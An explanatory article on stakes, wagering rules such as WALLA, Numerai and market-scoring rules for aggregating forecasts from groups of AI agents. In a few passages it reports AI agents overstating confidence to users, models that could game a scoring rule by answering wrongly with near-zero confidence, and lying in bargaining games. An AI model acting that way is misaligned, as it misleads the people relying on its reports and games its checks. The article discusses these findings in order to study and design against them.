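# Stakes, wagers and prediction markets for decisions made by groups of AI agents

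## What a stake adds to a stated opinion

A staking mechanism requires anyone who makes a claim to risk something of value on it. They gain if the claim proves right and lose if it proves wrong. Bets, prediction markets and deposits that the author of a bad proposal forfeits all work this way. Researchers have begun to try these mechanisms on groups of AI agents, which are usually language models. The agents forecast events, propose actions or review each other's work, and they often disagree.

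Suppose a software team asks two AI agents whether a code change is safe, meaning that nobody will have to undo it within thirty days. Reviewer A puts the probability at 70%, and Reviewer B puts it at 40%.

If the team takes a vote, it gets one yes and one no. Reviewers with estimates of 99% and 49% would have produced the same tie, so the vote doesn't show how far apart the reviewers are.

In a debate, the reviewers exchange reasons and then answer again. The team gets their arguments, which may be the most useful part, and a second pair of numbers, which may fall outside the range of the first two. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes three agents in a ring, each reading one neighbour's answer before revising its own. In a medical example, the probability of the correct diagnosis rose above the highest value any of the three had given at the start, which simple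 averaging can't produce. If A and B both finish at 85%, the team can't tell from the number whether they reached it through a good argument or mutual encouragement.

When agents state their confidence, the team has both the 70% and the 40% and can average them to 55%. But A would have lost nothing by writing 95% instead. *The Confidence Game* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language-model agent was told its true chance of success on each task, then signalled high or low confidence to a user who was deciding whether to delegate. Although the agent had been told its chance was low on the hard tasks, it signalled high confidence on 56% of them.

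Now suppose the reviewers bet. A contract pays $1 if the change is safe and nothing otherwise, and A buys it from B for 55 cents. A estimates that the contract is worth 70 cents and B estimates 40, so each expects to gain 15 cents. Thirty days later, A is either 45 cents richer or 55 cents poorer. The trade reveals less than the stated numbers did, because it shows only that A's probability is above 55% and B's is below. But the bet gives each reviewer something to gain or lose, and it gives the team a track record to use next time.

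For strong models, a stake may add little beyond a consequence for being wrong. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put each case to nine language models in 16 forms, including requests for a probability and bets with fixed payoffs. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the model's other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining responses combined. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act if the prompt called the action a bet, even though the payoffs were the same. However, the study didn't test models that had something to gain by exaggerating, which is the situation a stake is meant for.

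### Where the idea comes from, and its parts

The modern proposal comes from Robin Hanson's *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990). Hanson complained that universities reward researchers for telling a good story rather than for being right. He wanted scientists to stake their reputations formally by betting on disputed questions in what he called "idea futures" markets. He found a precedent from about 1651, when chemical physicians challenged the established medical schools to divide several hundred patients by lot, treat half each and compare the number of funerals, with 300 florins bet on the result. A journal version of the proposal appeared in *Social Epistemology* in 1995.

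In Hanson's design, somebody words the claim and a judge agrees to give a verdict by a certain date. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. For example, one pays $10 if it rains on Monday, and the other pays $10 if it doesn't. Exactly one will pay, so the bank runs no risk. If people trade the rain coupon at $3.20, they are putting the chance of rain at 32%.

Anyone who builds such a mechanism has to settle the same four matters. In the code review they look like this:

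- What the reviewers put at risk. It could be money, tokens, play money, or influence over later reviews.
- Who may stake. If the agent that wrote the change may bet too, it brings knowledge that the reviewers lack, and also an interest in the outcome.
- How the claim is settled, that is, who or what decides which side was right and moves the stakes. Here a log of reversed changes would do. It fails if the team rejects the change, because nobody then finds out whether it was safe.
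- What the result does. It may only move balances, or it may decide how much each reviewer counts next time, or whether the team merges the change at all.

The best-known trial of Hanson's idea was in science. Before Camerer and colleagues tried to replicate 21 social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science*, they ran a market on which ones would replicate, and its prices forecast the results well. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) took this as proof that Hanson was right. Other researchers have added software traders to such markets, most recently language models. *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (2023) reports on people trading alongside bots, and *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) studies the same combination.

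The replication markets, however, support only part of what Hanson hoped for. Accurate prices show that bets can pool what people know. Hanson also expected stakes to make scientists more careful about their own claims, but forecasting whether someone else's result will replicate doesn't test that.

### Three jobs

A stake can draw out an honest belief. For example, A may want to write 95% to get the change through, but write its real estimate of 70% because it expects to lose by exaggerating. A stake can also affect how much weight the team gives each belief. Listening more to A because A has risked more, or has won more in the past, can improve the decision even if neither reviewer changes its stated opinion. Finally, a stake can deter careless objections if B must post a bond, a fixed deposit that it loses if its objection fails.

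Evidence that stakes help a group weight opinions is easy to mistake for evidence that they improve judgement. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether six other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. In one condition they answered yes or no. In the other they also bet between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency, LLMCoin, on each prediction. Accuracy was 79.1% without bets and 81.5% with them, a difference that chance could plausibly explain (p = .089). But larger bets were right more often, with 168 of the 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more correct, compared with 74% of bets of 1,000 or less. The study is therefore good evidence that bets can help weight opinions, but weak evidence that they improve judgement. However, the yes-or-no condition never asked for a confidence rating, which might have been as useful for weighting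 as the bets.

A stake can deter an agent from breaking its commitments, but an agent can keep every commitment and still have terrible judgement. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses a theoretical market in which AI agents have reputations to protect and must post collateral. In that market, raising the required stake never widens the range of situations in which an agent gains by breaking its commitments. But a bond big enough to stop frivolous objections could also deter reviewer B from reporting a 60% suspicion that the change is unsafe, which the team would want to hear.

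### Scoring a probability

Testing whether a stake has made reports more honest or more accurate requires a way to score probabilities. The usual starting point is calibration, which *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) defines as whether cases assigned probability p turn out correct at roughly frequency p. If A is calibrated, about seven in ten of the changes it rates 70% likely to be safe should be safe. A single change is not enough to check this. Calibration is also not enough on its own. If 60% of all changes are safe, a reviewer that always answers 60% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between them. Calibration also differs from consistency, because a model can act in line with its stated probabilities even when they are badly wrong.

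A scoring rule assigns each report a score once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Two such rules are the most common in the literature. Here, r is the reported probability that the change is safe, and o is 1 if it turns out safe and 0 if not.

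- The Brier score, written so that higher is better, is 1 − (r − o)². (Many authors give only the squared error, in which case lower is better.)
- The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened: ln r if the change was safe, ln(1 − r) if it wasn't.

Suppose A really does hold 70%, and consider three things it might report.

| A's report | Brier score if safe | Brier score if unsafe | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
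|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7500 | 0.7500 | 0.7500 | −0.693 |
| 70% | 0.9100 | 0.5100 | 0.7900 | −0.611 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | 0.0975 | 0.7275 | −0.935 |

By exaggerating to 95%, A gains 0.0875 in the 70% of cases where the change is safe and loses 0.4125 in the other 30%. Its expected score falls by 0.0625, the square of the 0.25 exaggeration. In general, if A believes the change is safe with probability p and reports r, its expected Brier score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². The middle term reflects A's uncertainty about the change and doesn't depend on its report. The last term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when r = p.

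*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) gives a short proof for the logarithmic score. The expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p, and the curve bends downward everywhere, so the expected score is highest there. The practical drawback is that a report of 100% scores minus infinity if it is wrong. *Rewarding Doubt* therefore cuts the score off near 0 and 1, which removes the model's incentive to distinguish between probabilities within either of those narrow bands.

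Rules that look just as sensible can fail to reward honest probabilities. Suppose A stated a probability r that the change was safe, and the team gave it r points if the change was safe and 1 − r if it wasn't. If A believed the probability was 70%, saying so would earn it 0.58 points on average, while claiming certainty would earn 0.70, so A should always claim certainty. Another rule, common in training language models, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the stated probability. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that a model trained with this rule will be overconfident.

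Economists call a mechanism incentive-compatible when an honest report is each participant's best choice. A strictly proper score meets this condition only if the forecaster maximises its expected score and has nothing else to gain from its report. If A also receives a bonus for being trusted, equal to half its stated probability, its best report under the Brier score rises from 70% to 95%. The agent in *The Confidence Game* had a similar incentive.

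A subtler problem arises when the forecaster also chooses the answer it rates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state near-zero confidence in it, and avoid almost all of the penalty. The training method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) guards against this by awarding one point for a correct answer and subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence. A model that has probability p of being right, and reports p as its confidence, then scores p² on average. An answer with a 50% chance of being right therefore scores 0.25 on average, while a deliberate mistake stated with zero confidence scores 0. If the penalty were logarithmic instead, the 50% answer would average about −0.19, and the deliberate mistake would score higher.

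### What a model can lose

A person who loses $20 still has $20 less the next day, but a language model owns nothing. When it loses 10,000 LLMCoin, a number in the conversation gets smaller. Once the conversation ends, the model answers its next question just as it would have after a win. Experiments in which agents "had something at stake" can therefore differ considerably in what a loss changes.

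Todasco's coins are a stake that exists only in the prompt. The model is told that it is betting, but losing changes nothing outside the text. Such a stake could still work, since text affects what models write, but it would work as an instruction does. The evidence on incentives of this type is mostly discouraging. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, promised 23 models money for correct answers and found no detectable effect on performance. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, worked out which outcomes each of seven models preferred, then told the models that a sponsor would fund one of them if their essay or translation won a contest. Work done for a preferred outcome beat work done for a dispreferred one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the model to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time.

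*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. The promise of $1,000 raised models' reported motivation and made them more likely to pick a task, but its effect on the quality of their work varied by model. All of these studies measured effort, and none tested whether a stake makes models state probabilities more honestly.

The effect of a stake may depend on whether the rules enforce it or it is only stated in words. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) describes a bargaining game that subtracted a penalty from a player's result for misstating its valuation. The size of the penalty influenced lying more than anything else varied in that game. In a public-goods game where the incentive was only restated in words, instructions that forbade or permitted manipulation had about three times as much effect as the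 incentive. The games also differ in other ways, and even the penalty was only points in a game.

When a formula sets the stake, the experimenter computes the bet from the model's stated confidence. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), each agent started with $100 and bet whenever its confidence exceeded the market price of its answer. It spent a share of its wealth equal to the difference between the two, up to 95%. At a price of 50 cents, reviewer A would bet $20 on "safe", and reviewer B, whose 40% amounts to 60% confidence in "unsafe", would bet $10. Losses matter because wealth carries over across 50 questions and a poorer agent moves the price less. But the model never decides how much to risk, so the design tests the weighting of opinions. The weights can be only as good as the stated confidence, and the agents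 in this study tended to claim 90% to 100%.

A learned stake adds more, because wins and losses train the part of the system that chooses the bet. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) attached a small neural network to each language model. The network reads the model's internal state after the question and sets a wager, which becomes the weight of that model's forecast. Training on past payouts teaches the network to bet more where its model tends to beat the others, and nothing where it predicts the model will do worse. Luo and colleagues also prove that honest forecasts are each agent's best choice under their payout rule. Their experiments don't test this incentive, because they froze the language models and trained only the betting networks, so payouts could not change the forecasts.

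## Wagers that set how much each agent's forecast counts

Luo and colleagues built their betting networks on a rule that earlier researchers had designed for human forecasters. Lambert, Langford and colleagues, in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, proposed it in 2008 under the name weighted-score wagering. Each agent submits a forecast and a wager, and a proper scoring rule grades the forecast at settlement. The agent's payout is its wager times the gap between its own score and the group's average score, where each score in the average counts in proportion to the wager behind it:

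payoutᵢ = wᵢ × (sᵢ − Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ)

Suppose agents X, Y and Z forecast whether a code change is safe. Each forecast receives the Brier score from the previous section, 1 − (r − o)².

| Agent | Forecast | Wager | Score if safe | Payout if safe | Score if unsafe | Payout if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 10 | 0.99 | +1.575 | 0.19 | −2.925 |
| Y | 0.6 | 5 | 0.84 | +0.0375 | 0.64 | +0.7875 |
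| Z | 0.3 | 5 | 0.51 | −1.6125 | 0.91 | +2.1375 |

If the change is safe, the wager-weighted average score is 0.8325, so X receives 10 × (0.99 − 0.8325) = 1.575. If it is unsafe, the average is 0.4825 and X loses 2.925. The payouts sum to zero in both cases, so whoever runs the mechanism needs no money of their own.

The wagers also serve as weights for combining the forecasts. Linear pooling takes the weighted average, which here is (9 + 3 + 1.5) / 20 = 0.675. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives about 0.729. The two can differ considerably when one agent is nearly certain. If Z had said 0.01 instead of 0.3, the linear pool would be 0.60 and the logarithmic pool 0.51. If Z had said zero, the logarithmic pool would be zero whatever X and Y forecast.

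Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, show that the rule works as a side bet between every pair of agents. In each pair, the agent with the less accurate forecast pays the other, and it pays more when the wagers are larger. If the change is safe, Z pays X 1.20 and Y 0.4125, and Y pays X 0.375. No agent can lose more than its wager. The rule is also "sybilproof": an agent gains nothing by splitting its wager among several fake identities. Lambert and colleagues prove that it is essentially the only rule of its kind that combines sybilproofness with balanced books, equal treatment of participants, better expected pay for better forecasts, and payouts that depend only on each agent's share of the total wager.

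Because the payouts sum to zero, the forecasters as a group earn nothing. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) extends the rule to a market with a client, who pays according to how well the pooled forecast scores compared with the client's own.

X should report what it believes. Its forecast affects its payout only through its own score, which the rule multiplies by 5 at these wagers (its wager of 10 times the others' share of the total, one half). Multiplying a proper score by a fixed positive number doesn't change which report is best. Based on its own beliefs, each agent expects to profit (X by 1.125, Y by 0.3375 and Z by 1.0125), though they can't all be right.

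### Two problems with agents that learn

Under this rule, an agent has little reason to choose a moderate wager. If X wagers w and the other agents wager V in total, X's payout is wV/(w + V) times its lead, meaning its own score minus the others' average score. The first factor grows with w, though ever more slowly, so X should wager as much as the rules allow if it expects a positive lead and nothing if it expects a negative one. Because a slight lead and a large one call for the same bet, the wagers show which agents expect to do better than the rest but not by how much, which also makes them a poor signal to learn from.

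The other problem is that X can sometimes do better by misreporting its belief. The argument above assumed that the number multiplying X's score was fixed. Suppose X thinks the change has a 50% chance of being safe and wagers 10. It also knows that the other agents have looked at the code more closely, and that they tend to wager 30 in total when a change is safe but only 10 when it isn't. The rule multiplies X's score by 7.5 in the safe case and by 5 in the unsafe case. Because the safe case counts for more, X does best by reporting 7.5 / (7.5 + 5) = 60%.

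This can happen with any agent that treats the others' behaviour as evidence, but not if X has what Lambert and colleagues call immutable beliefs, which nothing the others report would change. Lambert and colleagues show that the distortion fades as each agent's share of the total wagered shrinks. If X wagered 1 instead of 10, its best report would be about 52%. The distortion is therefore less of a concern in a crowd of hundreds than in a team of three or four AI agents.

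### The repair, step by step

WALLA, the mechanism that Luo and colleagues published in July 2026, changes the payout in two ways. It compares each agent with a baseline, b, that leaves that agent out. It then subtracts a charge that grows with the square of the wager:

payout = w × (s − b) − c × w²

The baseline fixes the honesty problem. X's score now has only X's own wager in front of it, and nothing that the other agents do can change that number. X's best report goes back to 50%, even if the others' wagers carry information. (The idea of leaving the agent out is older. Lambert and colleagues describe a 2004 rule by Kilgour and Gerchak that subtracts the average score of the other members, but it exposes everyone to the same possible loss and rewards fake identities.)

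The charge fixes the all-or-nothing problem. If an agent expects a lead of A over the baseline, its expected payout from a wager of w is wA − cw². This changes at the rate A − 2cw as the wager grows, so it peaks at w = A/(2c). An agent that expects twice the lead should wager twice as much. An agent that expects no lead should wager nothing, which removes its forecast from the pool.

In the example, X believes its 90%. It expects a score of 0.91 for itself, 0.82 for Y and 0.55 for Z, which is a lead of 0.225 over the average of the other two. With c = 0.01, its best wager is 0.225 / 0.02 = 11.25. Here is what X expects to earn at various wagers if the others stay at 5 each:

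| X's wager | Weighted-score wagering | WALLA with c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 1.125 | 1.250 |
| 11.25 | 1.191 | 1.266 |
| 20 | 1.500 | 0.500 |
| 40 | 1.800 | −7.000 |

The formula for the best wager holds for any forecast, good or bad. An agent can therefore learn how much to bet without learning to forecast better, and the experiments rely on this.

Under the Brier score, however, an agent that is sure of its own probability always expects to beat anyone who disagrees with it. X's expected lead of 0.225 is the average of 0.09 and 0.36, the squared gaps between its forecast and the other two. If every agent based its wager on its expected lead, the agents with the most unusual opinions would bet the most, which is not what a team wants. The wager becomes a useful weight only when the agent has also learned from experience how often it turns out to be right when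 the others disagree.

### What the repair costs

WALLA's payouts no longer sum to zero, because each agent now faces a different baseline. With the original wagers of 10, 5 and 5 and no charge, the three payouts would sum to +1.05 if the change is safe and −1.95 if it isn't. At c = 0.01 the charge brings in 1.50, so the operator comes out ahead in both cases. At c = 0.005 it brings in only 0.75, so the operator loses 0.30 if the change is safe.

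Luo and colleagues prove that the operator's loss on a question has a fixed limit, which is 1/(4c) for this score, no matter how many agents take part or how much they wager. A larger c lowers the limit but also shrinks every wager. An agent that does very badly can now lose more than it wagered, because the charge comes on top of its lost bet.

The charge also weakens the protection against fake identities, because splitting a wager of 10 into two wagers of 5 halves the total charge. In the small example, X wouldn't gain by splitting, because each of its identities would then count in the other's baseline. But if the others had wagered 100 in total and X's expected lead were the same, splitting would raise X's expected payout from 1.25 to about 1.64. Luo and colleagues didn't set out to satisfy sybilproofness, which would matter in an open market where anyone can register another agent.

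Finally, the designer has to choose between two baselines. WALLA I uses the wager-weighted average of the other agents' scores. WALLA II first averages the other agents' forecasts and then scores the result. This choice determines whether an agent can make money without knowing anything.

In the first table, Y's payout is positive whether or not the change is safe. Y may have arrived at its 60% honestly, but an agent with no view about the code could guarantee itself a profit if it knew the other forecasts. If it wagered 5 and reported 70%, the wager-weighted average of X's and Z's forecasts, it would earn 0.30 under the original rule in either case. This is arbitrage, and it works because the Brier score of an average forecast is always better than the average of the separate scores, unless the forecasts are identical. WALLA I also allows it if the wager is small enough. Under WALLA II,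 reporting the average only matches the baseline, so the agent takes a small loss after the charge.

As a trade-off, WALLA II lacks "normality", the property that an agent's expected payout falls when, in its own view, a rival's forecast improves. Luo and colleagues give a counterexample in which one agent believes the chances are even. A rival with a wager of 1 forecasts 100%, and another with a wager of 2 forecasts 0%, so the rivals' average, weighted by wager, is 33%. If the first rival moves to 50%, which the agent considers exactly right, the average drops to 17%, further from 50% than before, because the first rival's error had partly offset the second's. The agent's expected lead therefore rises from 0.028 to 0.111.

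For independent AI services that can guess one another's forecasts, arbitrage seems the bigger risk, which favours WALLA II. Both problems matter less for a team that runs all its own agents.

### How well the learned wagers work

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four open language models from 2024. Each has 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they are far weaker than current leading models. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are general-purpose models, Aloe is a version of Llama 3 trained further on medicine, and BioMistral was trained on biomedical texts. With its weights frozen, each model produced probabilities for the possible answers, and its betting network set a wager between 0 and 1.

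After each question, the network could calculate the best bet in hindsight from its own payout alone. Dividing the payout by the wager and adding back the charge gives the lead, s − b, without revealing any other agent's forecast or wager. Training moved the network's wagers toward that best bet, and all the networks learned at the same time. The researchers then stopped the training and scored the pooled forecasts on questions the networks hadn't seen.

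The questions came from four existing sets. MedMCQA draws on Indian medical entrance exams, MMLU covers 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions. PubMedQA asks yes-or-no questions about medical research, each with an abstract that helps answer it. In one PubMedQA test, four copies of Aloe answered each question, and only one of them, picked at random, saw the abstract. In another, one of the four different models saw the abstract.

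The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with WALLA I and linear pooling in the last column. The centrally trained weights come from stacked generalization, in which a single network takes the internal states of all the models as input and learns how to combine them.

| Test | Equal weights | Best single model | Centrally trained weights | WALLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 76.45 | 79.77 | 82.66 | 81.17 |
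| MMLU | 85.15 | 87.18 | 87.09 | 86.78 |
| ARC-Challenge (trained on MMLU) | 87.39 | 90.43 | 90.35 | 89.89 |
| PubMedQA, four copies of Aloe | 71.66 | 87.57 (with the abstract) | 87.76 | 87.00 |
| PubMedQA, four different models | 76.46 | – | 84.82 | 82.11 |

WALLA beat equal weights in every comparison, by 1.6 to 15.3 points. The largest gain came when one copy had information the others lacked. There, the networks learned to bet high when their model had seen the abstract and close to zero when it hadn't. WALLA did much less well against the best single model, gaining 1.4 points on MedMCQA but scoring about half a point below Gemma 2 alone on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. It also trailed the centrally trained weights in every comparison, usually by less than 1.5 points. The central network uses every model's internal states, so a team that controls all its agents would not gain accuracy by choosing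 WALLA, which is meant for groups whose members can't or won't share those states.

PackLLM, a simpler method that needs no training, also sometimes did better than WALLA. It gives more weight to models that are better at predicting the prompt's text. In the last test in the table, it reached 83.60%, compared with WALLA's 82.11%. But when a second model received an irrelevant abstract, PackLLM dropped to 77.02% while WALLA scored 81.15%. WALLA's networks had apparently learned something about whether an abstract helped, as well as whether one was present.

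The hardest test for WALLA was BayesX, a synthetic forecasting set that the researchers built. Each question starts with a prior probability of 10% or 90%, and the evidence moves the correct answer toward 50%. A model that sees the evidence is therefore better informed but less confident, so weighting by confidence favors the less informed models. With four copies of Gemma 2, one of which saw the evidence, weighting by confidence left the pooled forecast 44 percentage points from the correct probability on average. Equal weights left it 33 points off, WALLA 8.7 and the centrally trained weights 6.5.

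With 12 copies, WALLA's error grew to 24 points, compared with 7.9 for the centrally trained weights and 41 for equal weights. The informed copy still received the largest weight on every question, but the 11 uninformed copies probably each kept betting a little, and the small bets added up. When a group has many uninformed members, each must bet almost exactly nothing, and the networks didn't learn to do that. Something similar may have happened on PubMedQA, where the gap in Brier score between WALLA's pool and the best copy more than doubled as the group went from four copies to 12.

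Other design choices had little effect on accuracy in the tests in the table. WALLA I and WALLA II were almost equally accurate, although no agent in these experiments was attempting arbitrage. Logarithmic pooling changed accuracy by less than a point, but it often made the pooled probabilities more trustworthy. On MedMCQA, it cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 7.6 points to 2.1.

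Correcting the models' confidence before they bet made a bigger difference. It raised WALLA's accuracy with four different models on PubMedQA from 82.11% to 86.18%. The centrally trained weights had lower accuracy, but they were used with uncorrected forecasts, so the comparison favours WALLA.

Luo and colleagues also corrected only Gemma 2's forecasts, to test whether better calibration would increase its payouts. On MedMCQA, its average loss per question fell by about half, from 0.0093 to 0.0045. On MMLU, the loss also fell, but by much less than the uncertainty in the estimates. The payouts can therefore reward better forecasts, but the researchers made the correction, and no model changed a forecast to earn more.

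In the main tests the forecasts were identical under every method, so any difference in results came from the weights given to them. The results are evidence that a model's internal state contains information about when that model will beat the others, and that a small network can extract it. They don't show that betting was needed, since training a network to match the best bet in hindsight is ordinary prediction of a number. The payout adds a way to deliver that number to each agent privately.

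### Numerai: stakes on models, placed by people

Numerai, a hedge fund that has traded shares since 2015, is probably the largest working example of forecasts weighted by stakes. Outside data scientists train machine-learning models on its data and submit predictions about stocks. They can stake a cryptocurrency, NMR, on their own models. Numerai averages the submissions, weighted by stake, into its Stake-Weighted Meta Model and trades on the result. The stakes belong to people, who also choose what models to build.

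Numerai's *Staking* page explains that any submission, even a random one, can be right by luck, so the company uses stakes to learn which predictions their makers stand behind. It scores models without a stake the same way as the others but gives them no weight, so staking deters junk as well as setting weights. If X, Y and Z had staked 10, 5 and 5 NMR and a fourth model with a better record had staked nothing, the fourth would have no influence on the fund.

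Under the payout rule that Numerai planned for its main tournament from November 2026, the return on a stake is 8 times one score plus 32 times another. The first score measures how well the model's predictions match later stock returns, after Numerai has removed certain common patterns from them. The second measures what the model adds to the combined forecast. With scores of 0.02 and 0.005, a stake of 10 NMR earns 32%, or 3.2 NMR. With scores of -0.02 and -0.005, it loses 3.2 NMR. A staker can gain at most 200% of the stake in a round and lose at most 100%. Numerai pays the winners itself and destroys what the losers forfeit, so the payouts don't sum to zero, unlike those in weighted-score wagering.

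The heavy weight on the second score has a similar purpose to WALLA's baseline. According to Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* page, the basic method removes from a model's predictions whatever the Meta Model already contains and scores only the remainder. Copying the Meta Model therefore earns nothing on this score. In the forum thread *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*, one participant accepted that such payouts help the fund adjust its weights, but called them unfair to users, who expect to earn money for accurate predictions.

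Numerai has no counterpart to WALLA's quadratic charge. The percentage return is the same whether someone stakes 1 NMR or 1,000, so anyone who expects a positive return and doesn't mind risk has an incentive to stake as much as they can. Stakes vary in practice, but partly because people differ in wealth and risk tolerance. A participant in *What is test data used for?* objected to the weighting for these reasons, and added that models with large stakes and poor results are easy to find.

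In principle, losses should correct this, because a model that keeps losing has less left to stake and a winning model can stake more. Luo and colleagues study an idealized version in which agents stake their whole balance on every question, and each balance then changes in proportion to the probability its owner gave to the actual outcome. X, Y and Z, starting with 10, 5 and 5, would hold about 13.3, 4.4 and 2.2 if the change turned out to be safe. Luo and colleagues prove that if the balances start out reflecting how far the team trusts each agent, they continue to do so in the way Bayes' rule prescribes. The proof assumes honest agents, but under this payout an agent could often raise its expected winnings by exaggerating.

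Numerai's weights are corrected slowly. Scoring takes 60 days and 64 rounds overlap, so a bad model can influence the fund for months before its first loss settles. Under earlier payout rules, participants could also choose how much one of the scores counted toward their payouts. A participant in *Numerai Fireside Chat Aftermath* complained that most large stakers chose a low setting for the score meant to correct the weights, which left the correction slow or absent. The suggested remedy was to base the weights on a "virtual stake", which would change by the same formula for everyone.

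Numerai evidently believes that weighting forecasts by stake beats a plain average. In February 2025 it also adopted stake weights for scoring contributions in its cryptocurrency tournament, replacing a simpler weighting of models with at least 1 NMR staked. But its *Staking* page gives only reasons for the practice, with no figures comparing it with equal weights. The fund's returns can't be used to make that comparison either. According to Numerai's *Office Hours with Arbitrage*, the Meta Model goes through a large optimization step before the fund trades, so a good year could be due as much to that step as to the stakes.

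In the forum thread *About the Stake Weighted Meta Model*, a participant posted a program that uses Numerai's public results to plot the average score of all staked models, the same average weighted by stake, and the averages for the 3, 10 and 30 models with the largest stakes. The plot would show whether people stake more on better models, but not whether weighting by stake improves the combined forecast. The program averages the models' scores instead of scoring their average forecast, which can do well even when the individual models don't, if their errors cancel. A direct test would build the stake-weighted and equally weighted forecasts from the individual submissions and score both against the same stock returns.

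## Prediction markets: how prices form and how well they forecast

Numerai's participants submit forecasts, and a formula combines them. In a prediction market, people instead buy and sell contracts on an event, and the resulting price serves as the group's forecast.

The usual contract, like the one reviewers A and B traded earlier, pays $1 if the code change is safe and nothing otherwise. Traders buy when the price is below their own probability and sell when it is above. If buyers want more contracts at 55 cents than sellers offer, the price rises until the two sides match. This is why people read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) explains that the form of the contract determines whether its price reveals a probability, a mean or a median.

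### Prices and beliefs

A market price can differ from the traders' average belief. Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004) describes a case where each trader has a fixed budget and puts all of it on whichever side looks better. At a price of 75 cents, a dollar buys 1.33 "yes" contracts or 4 "no" contracts. Every "yes" contract needs a matching "no" contract, so three-quarters of the dollars must be on "yes". If rich and poor traders hold similar beliefs, 75% of traders put the probability above 75%, but we can't tell from the price how far above. The average belief could be as low as 56%, if the other quarter of traders think the event is impossible, or as high as 94%, if the majority are certain it will happen.

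Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this is an extreme case. If traders bet in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price, the price equals their average belief, weighted by wealth. Under the other attitudes to risk they tried, the price was typically within about one percentage point of the average belief when traders disagreed only moderately.

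Whoever builds a market for AI agents can choose the agents' betting rule, whereas human traders' rule has to be estimated. Agents instructed to bet everything on their preferred side would produce the kind of price Manski described, which is a poor guide to their average belief.

### A market maker that always quotes a price

An exchange that only matches buyers with sellers works badly for small groups. Chen and Pennock (2012) point out in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that when a market has few traders, posting an offer gives away information with little chance of any benefit. Traders also have a reason not to accept offers. If B offers to sell at 55 cents, A should wonder what B has noticed in the code. In theory, traders who start from the same assumptions and reason perfectly would never trade.

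An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade, solves both problems. Its sponsor accepts a limited loss in return for the forecast. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes the best-known version. The market always displays a probability, and anyone may replace it with their own. At settlement, each trader receives the logarithmic score of the probability they entered and pays the score of the one they replaced. For example, a trader who raises the probability from 50% to 70% receives the score for 70% minus the score for 50%.

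In practice, traders buy contracts rather than enter probabilities. Suppose traders as a group have bought *s* contracts on "safe" and *u* on "unsafe". The total they have paid follows a cost function:

C = b × ln(e^(s/b) + e^(u/b))

A trade costs the difference between C after it and C before it. The price of "safe" is the rate at which C rises as *s* grows:

price = e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + e^(u/b))

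The sponsor chooses b, which sets how many contracts it takes to move the price. Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 50 cents and C is 100 × ln 2, or 69.31. To move the price to 70 cents, A must buy 100 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 84.73 contracts. C rises to 120.40, so A pays $51.08, an average of 60 cents per contract. If the change is safe, the contracts pay $84.73 and A gains $33.65. If it isn't, A loses $51.08.

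These amounts are exactly the changes in A's logarithmic score, multiplied by 100. If the change is safe, the score improves from ln 0.5 to ln 0.7, a gain of 0.3365. If it is unsafe, the score falls from ln 0.5 to ln 0.3, a loss of 0.5108. Because the logarithmic rule is proper, A does best on average by moving the price to its real belief and stopping there:

| A moves the price to | Contracts bought | Cost (and loss if unsafe) | Gain if safe | Expected gain if A believes 70% |
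|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.55 | $22.31 | $18.23 | $6.07 |
| 70% | 84.73 | $51.08 | $33.65 | $8.23 |
| 80% | 138.63 | $91.63 | $47.00 | $5.41 |
| 95% | 294.44 | $230.26 | $64.19 | −$24.15 |

This holds for a trader that trades once. An agent that expects to trade again might first push the price the wrong way, let others follow, and then profit by correcting the price.

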